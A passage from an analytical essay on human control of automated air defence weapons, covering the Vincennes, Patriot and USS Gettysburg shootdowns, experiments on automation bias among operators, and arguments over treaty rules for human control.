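| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | An operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
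| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 | Rogers turns the firing key five seconds into the minute |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit |

The tapes show an airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor and transmitting a civilian IFF code throughout. Crew members on another American warship, USS Sides, also remembered the climb and the civilian code.

The mistake about the type of aircraft began with a stray IFF reply. An operator saw a reply in a military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had set the equipment to listen for replies from around the airport, and it did not follow the airliner unless someone moved the setting by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, which the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog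 of War* treats as established. The ship's main computers recorded only the civilian code, but the operator reported an F-14 over a voice circuit and a colleague put that label on the large screen. An officer had a sailor check the airline timetable, but the sailor did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

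The reports of a descent are harder to explain. From about 15 miles, the operator who coordinated tactical information kept saying that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed, although his own console showed it climbing. Three colleagues agreed with him, perhaps not independently. The investigation never reconciled their testimony with the tapes. Its medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are convinced of a story reject information that does not fit it.

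The tapes also suggest a less psychological explanation, that crew members may have confused the airliner with another aircraft, or the moments before the launch with those after it. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, but Sides was tracking it as 4131, so the computers merged the two tracks under 4131. Three minutes later, a British warship's system used 4474 for a friendly jet more than 100 miles away, flying at 448 knots, and somebody on the Vincennes called up that number for five seconds. Two crew members later remembered seeing the airliner at about 450 knots, but the tapes recorded about 380. They also remembered a height of 7,800 feet, which the airliner had passed about two minutes earlier as it climbed and passed again only after the missiles had hit it. This evidence makes an ordinary mix-up plausible but does not prove that one happened.

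Rogers had little chance of noticing the error from his displays. Four screens, each 42 inches square, showed the position, course and label of every track, but they could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number on small readouts at individual consoles. Rogers did not normally use his, and he was busy with the gunboats, a jammed gun, and a turn so sharp that books fell off the desks. He relied on his senior air defence officer, who had a readout in front of him but did not check it. That officer told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

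The crew also carried out much of the launch by hand. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar for the airliner. The officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong buttons, and the computer kept prompting him to select a weapon. He found the right button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. People took part in every stage of this engagement, but nobody rechecked what the aircraft was during any of them.

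### Whether Aegis worked as designed

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the investigation and wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed". Its sensors had collected accurate data, and nobody had advertised it as able to identify a type of aircraft, which still required human judgement. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that this conclusion disappointed many critics of the Navy's shipbuilding, who had expected the investigators to find more fault with the $570 million system.

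The finding is well supported for the radar and the computers, because analysts recovered nearly all the data and found no anomalies. But the designers had left the one figure that contradicted the crew off the large screens. Crowe himself asked the Navy to consider showing on them whether a contact was climbing or descending. He and the defence secretary had visited a mock-up of the system and thought that a captain needed some way to separate the crucial information from the rest.

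The officials disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it was decisive. He also argued that the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the contact would have stayed "unknown assumed enemy" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

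Crowe meant this as a defence of the crew, but it is also a serious criticism of the arrangement they worked in. The label "unknown assumed enemy" came from a standing order that applied to every track originating in Iran. The computers' own rule for suspicious aircraft covered tracks above 55,000 feet flying at 1,150 knots or more, which no Airbus could match. A human rule therefore made the airliner a presumed enemy before anybody had examined it. Crist ordered his staff to correct the guidance.

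The airliner's crew could counter that presumption mainly by answering the radio, but they did not answer. The Vincennes sent five warnings on a military distress frequency, where the Navy's briefing told ships not to expect replies from airliners, and four on the civilian one. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and some on the military frequency addressed an "Iranian F-14". American ships in the region had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. That record may have encouraged crews to expect a military aircraft whenever they issued a challenge, although at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July.

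The crew of USS Sides had much the same information and reached a different conclusion. Two sailors recognised the aircraft as a regular Iranian airline flight and said they had reported this to an officer, who did not recall it. Their captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it was not transmitting with a fighter's radar and Iranian F-14s had little ability to attack ships. But the airliner was not flying towards the Sides, and the Sides was not fighting gunboats, so the comparison is a little unfair to Rogers.

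Rogers could hold fire, and did so when the aircraft was 20 miles away. His control was more than nominal, since his judgement decided the outcome. He had known about the contact for about four minutes, although Crist put the time he had for the final decision at under a minute. He was, however, poorly informed. An officer had called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, but the reports that followed all suggested otherwise. The arrangement as a whole therefore failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because the fact that should have stopped the attack was in the ship's computers but did not affect what the ship did.

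### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot units, mainly to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, judged their missile defence a substantial success. The crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

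The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on a Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men in the aircraft.

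The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were much too broad. Programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fit the criteria. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for another, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

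The missing IFF reply was also one of the criteria the computer had used to classify the track. If the crew took it as confirmation of the classification, they counted the same evidence twice. Waiting would have been a better check, because the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. A person seems to have approved this launch, since the inquiry describes the crew as firing the missile. But the crew's control was close to nominal, because they had only the computer's classification to identify the target and only a minute to question it.

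After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed in early April. Interference between radars created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries below were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. This type of Patriot missile has its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile, and the pilot was killed.

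People had set the rules, switched the system on and watched it, which are most of the reasons Horowitz and Scharre give for counting such systems as under meaningful human control. People had also added a safeguard. But the officer who set off the launch did so unintentionally, because they either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because, it said, there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

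In the third incident, the pilot of a US F-16 fired on a friendly Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile unit. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter and that the pilot responded by attacking a radar. The pilot and the Patriot crew each had equipment that indicated a threat from the other.

### Why a very low error rate was still too high

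The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls behind these incidents. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, which was "not exactly a surprise" after similar results in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share information nearly as well as people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot operated largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a war in which the coalition flew 41,000 sorties and the crews engaged nine enemy missiles.

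That ratio, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, has an effect that is easy to underestimate. Suppose that Patriot mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 20,000 and never missed a real missile. Over the whole war this would produce

41,000 / 20,000 ≈ 2 attacks on friendly aircraft

and 9 attacks on missiles, so 2 of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, would be against friends. These are the actual totals. The error rate for each observation must have been lower still, because many batteries could track the same aircraft, and the Board put the number of observations in the millions. An operator who had watched the system classify thousands of aircraft correctly had good reason to think it reliable. But what the operator needed to know was how often a track was really a missile when the system reported one, and the long record of correct classifications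 says little about that.

### Hawley's diagnosis

The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. An engineer at the main contractor had once told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A Safeguard crew gave permission to begin, and the computer fought most of the battle. This made sense in a nuclear war because there were no airliners or friendly jets at that height. Patriot works lower down, among all kinds of aircraft, where Hawley found its rules "brittle", meaning they could not cope reliably with unusual or ambiguous situations. In automatic mode, operators also had few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

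When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It changed its position during the 1991 Gulf War because people could not keep up with the details of intercepting a ballistic missile and the automatic mode seemed to work. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war confident in the system. It then trained Patriot crews less and staffed them with less experienced people, as if a more automatic system needed less skill. Hawley warned of the consequences in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people responsible for Patriot. After 2003, one of the Army's lead investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

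His main conclusion is that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. The Army had long required "positive human control" without defining it. He had spent most of his career with the weapon, and in his experience officials accepted nominal control, considering the requirement met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The crews had trained largely by memorising drills, which can teach an operator which button to press when a missile symbol appears but not when to suspect that the symbol is wrong. This left them no better than the software at handling situations they had not been prepared for.

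Hawley and the Board differ over the remedy. The Board wanted operators to be more involved, with new software, displays and training to support them. Hawley also wanted better training, but he doubted that people could reliably supervise such a system and was no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley does not oppose automatic engagement. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, an operator who insists on examining each one may let several through.

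### What the armed forces changed

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They needed its permission for every shot, and a ballistic missile often lands before there is time to ask. Hawley writes that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

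The Army also added checks on decisions to engage, and accepted that the system is not always right. Instructors began to cover incidents like those of 2003 and to teach crews how to question a classification. But the Army did not lengthen the training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became really proficient. Crews kept making similar mistakes in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

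The British inquiry recommended more research into failures of the Tornado's IFF and closer coordination over the use of airspace. According to the Ministry of Defence, the RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry also recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The ministry was already carrying out the recommendations in 2004. With such a warning, the Tornado's crew could have followed the existing procedures for returning without IFF. They had no reason to do so as long as they believed theirs was working.

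### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Hours earlier, the carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them, ejected before it hit, and survived.

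The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the Gettysburg's IFF had been failing intermittently. Among other faults, it showed old data and did not match replies to the tracks shared between ships. The Link 16 network had been unreliable for weeks, and Air Force Times reports that it was down for about three hours that evening. The crew on duty did not know the IFF was not working, because nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

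Other sources of information had gaps at the same time. The crew had reduced the cruiser's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning the attack on Yemen.

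The investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged his decision to shoot wrong given all the information available to him. This is harsher than Crowe's view of Rogers, and it is not obvious how a captain can be at fault for ignoring information that his equipment failed to deliver. The investigators argued that he could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and his crew's lack of skill. That is persuasive about the preceding weeks, when the failures kept recurring, but less so about the last minute. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025.

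A lawyer on the carrier group's staff was among the first to notice that something was wrong, when friendly markings appeared on a track that the crew had labelled as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, and other calls to stop went unheard or ignored. The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so an earlier order might not have saved the first jet. But the crew had also targeted a third F/A-18, although they did not fire at it.

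The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Accounts of why it missed are incomplete and differ slightly. TWZ describes the pilot accelerating hard, seeing the motor burn out, and watching the missile crash into the sea. Air Force Times describes evasive manoeuvres and says the missile exploded in the water. A missile loses speed after its motor burns out and has more trouble following a target that is accelerating away, but burnout alone would not explain the miss, because such missiles normally coast for part of their flight.

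U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's summary, attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" from the captain's subordinates, and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention the IFF or Link 16, so anyone who read only the summary would think that the crew had misused working equipment. But a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships well beyond this cruiser, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

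### When the machine was wrong and when people were

In the two Patriot shootdowns, the computer's classification was wrong and people acted on it. On the Vincennes, the computers had the right code and altitude, but the crew relied on their own account instead. On the Gettysburg, the equipment failed to supply evidence that the jets were friendly, and the crew treated the lack of evidence as meaningful. The published accounts do not establish whether a person or the software first identified the jets as missiles.

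Bode and Watts use both the Vincennes and Patriot to argue that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision. Their argument fits the Patriot crews well, but the crew of the Vincennes were not passive, and paying more attention to the machine would probably have saved the airliner. It is fair to criticise the Aegis displays for producing more information than a crew could absorb in a gunfight, but that does not mean a computer had taken over the decision.

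Their study also covers Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian air defence unit shot down after take-off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people aboard. By Iran's account, the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it to north, so the airliner appeared to be coming from the wrong direction. The operator mistook it for a hostile missile, could not reach a superior, and fired without permission. This weapon left more to its operator, who identified the target and decided to fire with very little automation involved, yet the result was much the same as in 1988.

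Telling crews to trust the machine less would have given the Tornado a better chance, but telling them to trust it more would have helped Flight 655. Neither instruction would have helped the crew of the Gettysburg much, because they did not know that their IFF was broken.

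## Why people supervising automated weapons miss errors

Armed forces put people in charge of automated weapons partly so that somebody can notice when the machine is wrong and take over. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes people worse at both tasks. Her paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits, but researchers still apply it to weapons.

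She argues that designers regard operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which are the hardest, and gets little practice because the machine does the ordinary work. Suppose a computer misidentifies one track in 10,000 and a crew handles 100 tracks in a shift. The crew will meet a mistake about once in 100 shifts. If engineers make the computer ten times more accurate, that becomes once in 1,000 shifts, and many operators will never see a mistake in their time on the job. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen applies this problem to autonomous weapons, using Mica Endsley's term "automation conundrum", which means that the better the automation, the less able people are to take over from it.

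Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer. Designers install it because it makes certain decisions faster or better than a person, and then ask a person to confirm that the decisions are right. The operator cannot redo a fast computer's calculations while it works, and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. For example, an air defence operator cannot recalculate an aircraft's speed from the radar echoes, but might know that friendly jets return along the same route every evening.

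### Automation bias

An operator with automation bias may fire at an aircraft because the computer labels it a missile. Psychologists call this an error of commission. The operator may also miss a real threat because the computer gave no alert, which is an error of omission.

People develop this habit because checking takes effort and rarely finds an error when the computer is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

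Relying on a machine is a bias only if the operator neglected other evidence or could have looked for some. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence besides the computer's classification, so a lack of information explains their mistake at least as well as automation bias does.

### Loss of vigilance

Air defence crews keep watch for hours, but people who watch for a rare event soon stop watching effectively. Bainbridge, citing experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display.

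An alarm can replace a human monitor, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but the Tornado's and the Gettysburg's IFF systems did not.

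### Loss of skill through disuse

An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few small adjustments, while a novice overshoots and then overcorrects. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may perform like the novice. People usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so this decline tends to show when they need more skill than normal.

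People also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. They learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching alone achieves little. In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and some worried that later generations would lack their skills. Something similar could happen in air defence. Officers who used to identify aircraft from raw radar returns and radio calls know how such evidence can mislead, but those who have only seen labelled tracks may not.

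Written procedures cannot solve this problem, because no procedure covers every fault. Bainbridge found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their judgment. Hawley made much the same complaint about the drills that Patriot crews memorised.

### Taking over without an up-to-date picture

Even a skilled operator needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge reported that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they formed predictions about what the process would do next, which they could not get from a single look at the instruments. An operator who has to act at once does not have these predictions.

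Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) that designers who give a person a moral decision without enough time or information have set an impossible task. They compare this to a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver never really had control, but may still be blamed if the car crashes.

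Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. This advice is harder to follow with weapons because, while a factory can often be shut down safely, an air defence battery that shuts down may let a real missile through.

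### Experiments on missile and aircraft displays

These mechanisms are hard to separate in an accident, because a tired, poorly trained and badly informed crew may suffer from all of them. Experiments can isolate one at a time, and most military experiments are about automation bias.

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, with up to 128 missiles in one strike. Mary Cummings, an engineer at MIT, and Stephanie Guerlain of the University of Virginia tested whether software should recommend which missile to send to a newly discovered target. Their paper, *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, describes an experiment with 64 engineering students, who each had about an hour and a half of training.

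The students worked from a printed table of missiles and targets that showed which missiles could reach the new target and how long remained to redirect each one. Each student solved one problem with this table alone and another in which shaded circles also ranked the possible missiles. Half of the students had received a piece of intelligence that the software could not take into account, which made its ranking wrong.

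Students decided faster with the recommendations, a large and statistically significant effect (p < .001). But their answers were not significantly more accurate overall (p = .222), and students with a wrong recommendation did worse than those with a correct one (p = .024). The last result fits automation bias, although those students may have done worse partly because their problem was harder, since they also had to work the extra intelligence into their answer. The experiment resembled combat in its time limits and conflicting information, but volunteers solved only two short problems on paper. They also only chose a missile for an assigned target, so the experiment did not test the decision to attack.

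For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

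People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 percent among those with the least background, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge are the most likely to rely too much on AI, and that people with a lot are better at judging when to rely on it.

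The rates alone do not establish this, because they count changes to right and wrong answers equally. The most knowledgeable participants changed their answers least, which could reflect stubbornness. Better evidence is that, among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that improved the answer rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

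The participants also found the task very hard. They got 53 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. People who do little better than chance have good reason to accept advice, so the results probably apply more to novices than to trained operators.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

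The cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public.

This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training made the difference. West Point selects its cadets, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, and AI became much more familiar in that time. Their greater AI background does not seem to explain the gap, because AI background did not predict errors in this analysis. But Kahn and colleagues tested only for a steady rise or fall, and could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.

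Under time pressure, the cadets did a task that air defence crews also do, but nothing was at stake and no colleagues were shouting reports at them. The whole survey took a median of 12 minutes, much less than Mackworth's half hour, so it provides no evidence about vigilance. Its design also could not measure errors of omission.

### When people reject good advice

Operators can also make mistakes because they distrust automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the night shift ran the process manually when managers were absent. She also cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner, as a military example, although the ship's Aegis system had not identified the aircraft as an airliner.

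In their own experiment, they report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is probably much too high because it counts every case in which a participant kept an answer after correct advice, apparently even when the advice agreed with that answer. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 45 percent of them, or roughly 1,580 trials. The analysis covers 1,592, so it is very unlikely to have excluded the trials in which the advice matched the participant's answer.

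Rejecting good advice matters because an operator who overrules an accurate system too readily can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose the system is wrong about 10 targets in 1,000. An operator catches half of those errors but also overrules 2 percent of the 990 correct identifications. Total errors then rise from 10 to about 25. In general, the operator reduces errors only if

share of errors caught × error rate > share of correct outputs overruled × (1 − error rate)

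Some errors are worse than others, however. If the operator corrects 5 errors that would have killed friendly aircrew, and makes 20 extra mistakes that only delay a shot while someone takes another look, most commanders would accept the trade. They might not if the delayed shots were at incoming missiles.

### Schwarz's claim about moral judgement

The experiments treat the operator's judgement as something a machine can mislead. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that working inside such a system changes the judgement itself. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz rejects the idea that a weapon is a neutral tool that leaves its user's values unchanged.

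Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, she starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility. To act as moral agents, people must see themselves as such, know enough to foresee the likely outcome, and reach the decision by a process that is their own. Schwarz argues that AI-enabled weapons undermine all of this:

- **Cognitive limits.** People who work with fast computers tend to use quick, automatic reasoning, which suppresses doubt, and come to treat the machine as the expert.
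- **Epistemic limits.** They cannot see what a recommendation is based on, and the system ignores anything that nobody has turned into data. An operator may know a human commander's prejudices and allow for them, but has no such familiarity with an algorithm.
- **Limits of time.** The system works at a speed that favours action over deliberation, and its predictions make the next step seem urgent.

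Schwarz fears an eventual "de-skilling of moral faculties". An operator who receives a list of suggested targets every few minutes might get used to asking which to attack first and stop asking whether to attack any of them. She accepts that training and long experience might overcome operators' cognitive limits, but points out that frequent software updates make it hard to build a stable understanding of the system.

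Schwarz's argument is theoretical, and the error data do not test it, because a person could be wrong about a question of fact, such as whether an aircraft has tapered wings, with their moral judgement intact. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, is more relevant. It cites a laboratory experiment in which people who had worked with an industrial robot were more likely to put the greater good above a moral rule. A machine can evidently sway a moral choice, but Schwarz describes a lasting change, and the same article notes that most such research has used brief encounters and a forced choice between two options.

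To test Schwarz's claim, researchers would have to follow operators for years. They could give soldiers moral problems to solve without a machine before they join a targeting unit and again two years later. They would also need to test similar soldiers who did other work in the same war, because war may blunt people's judgement whatever equipment they use. If Schwarz is right, the targeting staff would ask fewer questions the second time about who is near a target, propose fewer alternatives to an attack, and object less often to attacks that are lawful but cruel. The study could also find the opposite, since an operator who no longer has to calculate interceptions may have more attention left for the people on the ground.

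### Which remedies researchers have tested

One remedy is to show operators the information without a recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain chose this for their next prototype, which found the missiles that could reach a target but did not rank them. Their experiment suggests that this slows operators down, with no clear change in overall accuracy. They also cite a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft did better with an aid than those without one when its advice was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. The benefit of removing recommendations therefore depends on how often they would have been wrong.

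Telling people that a system has been thoroughly tested has a small effect on their decisions. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, describing the AI as extensively tested made people only 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer. The cadets responded more to such descriptions. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested, and 4.6 percent of the time when it was described as still in testing. Both advisers were wrong equally often in the experiment. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration, which it would be in real life if the description were true.

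Making people check the evidence for themselves seems more promising. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to question a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Requiring operators to justify each decision might help if it makes them look for other evidence, but it could become another log they fill in without thinking.

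Bainbridge's proposals included a short period of manual control in every shift and regular practice on simulators. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also warned that instructors cannot simulate unforeseen faults, so operators need to practise general ways of solving problems. These were recommendations rather than experimental findings, and none of the three experiments on missile and aircraft displays tested a remedy for long watches, faded skills or late takeovers.

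The evidence for training is mixed. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends formal standards for how well users must understand a system. The ten-point gap between the West Point cadets and the public is the largest difference in errors that these surveys report, but the cadets may have differed from the public before they were trained, so training may account for only part of it. Even the cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in 12, although the pictures showed enough to prove it wrong.

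## What these cases imply for rules on human control

A treaty could require a person to supervise every weapon, but trained people still accept some of a machine's mistakes, and people approved the attacks that went wrong in Belgrade and the Red Sea. Some scholars conclude that rules should focus less on the operator, while campaigners see weak control over existing weapons as a reason for stricter rules.

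### Ekelhof's objection to rules about the operator

Ekelhof warns that a rule based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the conduct of attacks, requires the people who plan or decide upon an attack to verify the target. In her F-16 example, those people are mostly at headquarters. If a new treaty made the operator's judgement the test of human control, planners might check targets less carefully because the operator was supposed to judge them later. The pilot above the clouds would satisfy the treaty by pressing the release switch, but could not correct a planner's mistake.

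When diplomats in Geneva debated a text on autonomous weapons in 2026, the British delegate said that focusing narrowly on responsibility at one point in a weapon's life risks missing other important kinds of control. The remark appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session.

Control by many people did not prevent the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, as critics can point out. Ekelhof could answer that no rule about bomber crews would have prevented it either. A rule about the staff's work might have, for example if it had required reviewers to use a source the original planner had not used and let anyone with a serious doubt suspend the target.

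That answer works for a building at known coordinates, but less well for a target that the weapon finds after launch. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari, a professor of international law, divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which particular person or object the weapon will attack. Sari argues that the duty concerns that particular person or object, and therefore continues until someone or something has identified it.

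Staff can complete all four tasks for a compound before the F-16 takes off, but they cannot complete the last one for a radar that a Harpy will find two hours after launch, because they know that radar only as a member of a class. An organisation's judgement can therefore replace the operator's only for targets that it has examined individually.

### Horowitz and Scharre's objection to a standard that old weapons would fail

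Horowitz and Scharre think that a standard for human control is too high if weapons in ordinary use would fail it. The history of bombing supports their view. A rule that allowed a 1941 crew to aim by eye but prohibited a pilot from relying on a guidance computer would favour the crew, which had far less control over the effect of its bombs.

Weapons that choose among targets are not new either. According to CNAS (2021), the United States has been developing weapons with autonomous functions for eight decades. One was a version of the Army's ATACMS missile, designed to carry six small guided munitions up to 190 miles. People would choose a group of armoured vehicles, and each munition would then pick one to attack. A ban on every weapon that selects its own target would cover this missile, even though people would already have decided to attack the whole group.

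However, long use does not make a weapon acceptable. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for most of the twentieth century before many states banned them in 1997. Many states also banned cluster munitions in 2008, after decades of use. For much of that time, any standard that had to allow the weapons in everyday use would have allowed both.

Horowitz and Scharre could reply that those bans followed years of evidence of civilian deaths and injuries, and that homing missiles have no comparable record. This is persuasive for a heat-seeking missile locked onto one aircraft. But by this reasoning, a weapon's record of harm matters more than how long armies have used it, and air defence crews have shot down two airliners, Iran Air Flight 655 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 466 people.

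Better guidance also cannot settle who should choose the target. An article in Just Security lists many tasks in an engagement, including tracking, aiming, timing the shot and homing, and notes that the Pentagon, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC have all been especially concerned with selecting and engaging specific targets. A JDAM does the homing, and the aircraft's computer helps with the timing. A standard could accept both and still require a person to have examined the target, so Horowitz and Scharre's argument is stronger against rules on guidance than against rules on selection.

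### Bode and Watts's warning about air defence

Bode and Watts draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of air defence. They argue that norms, meaning shared understandings of what is appropriate, can grow out of what armed forces repeatedly do, without any public decision.

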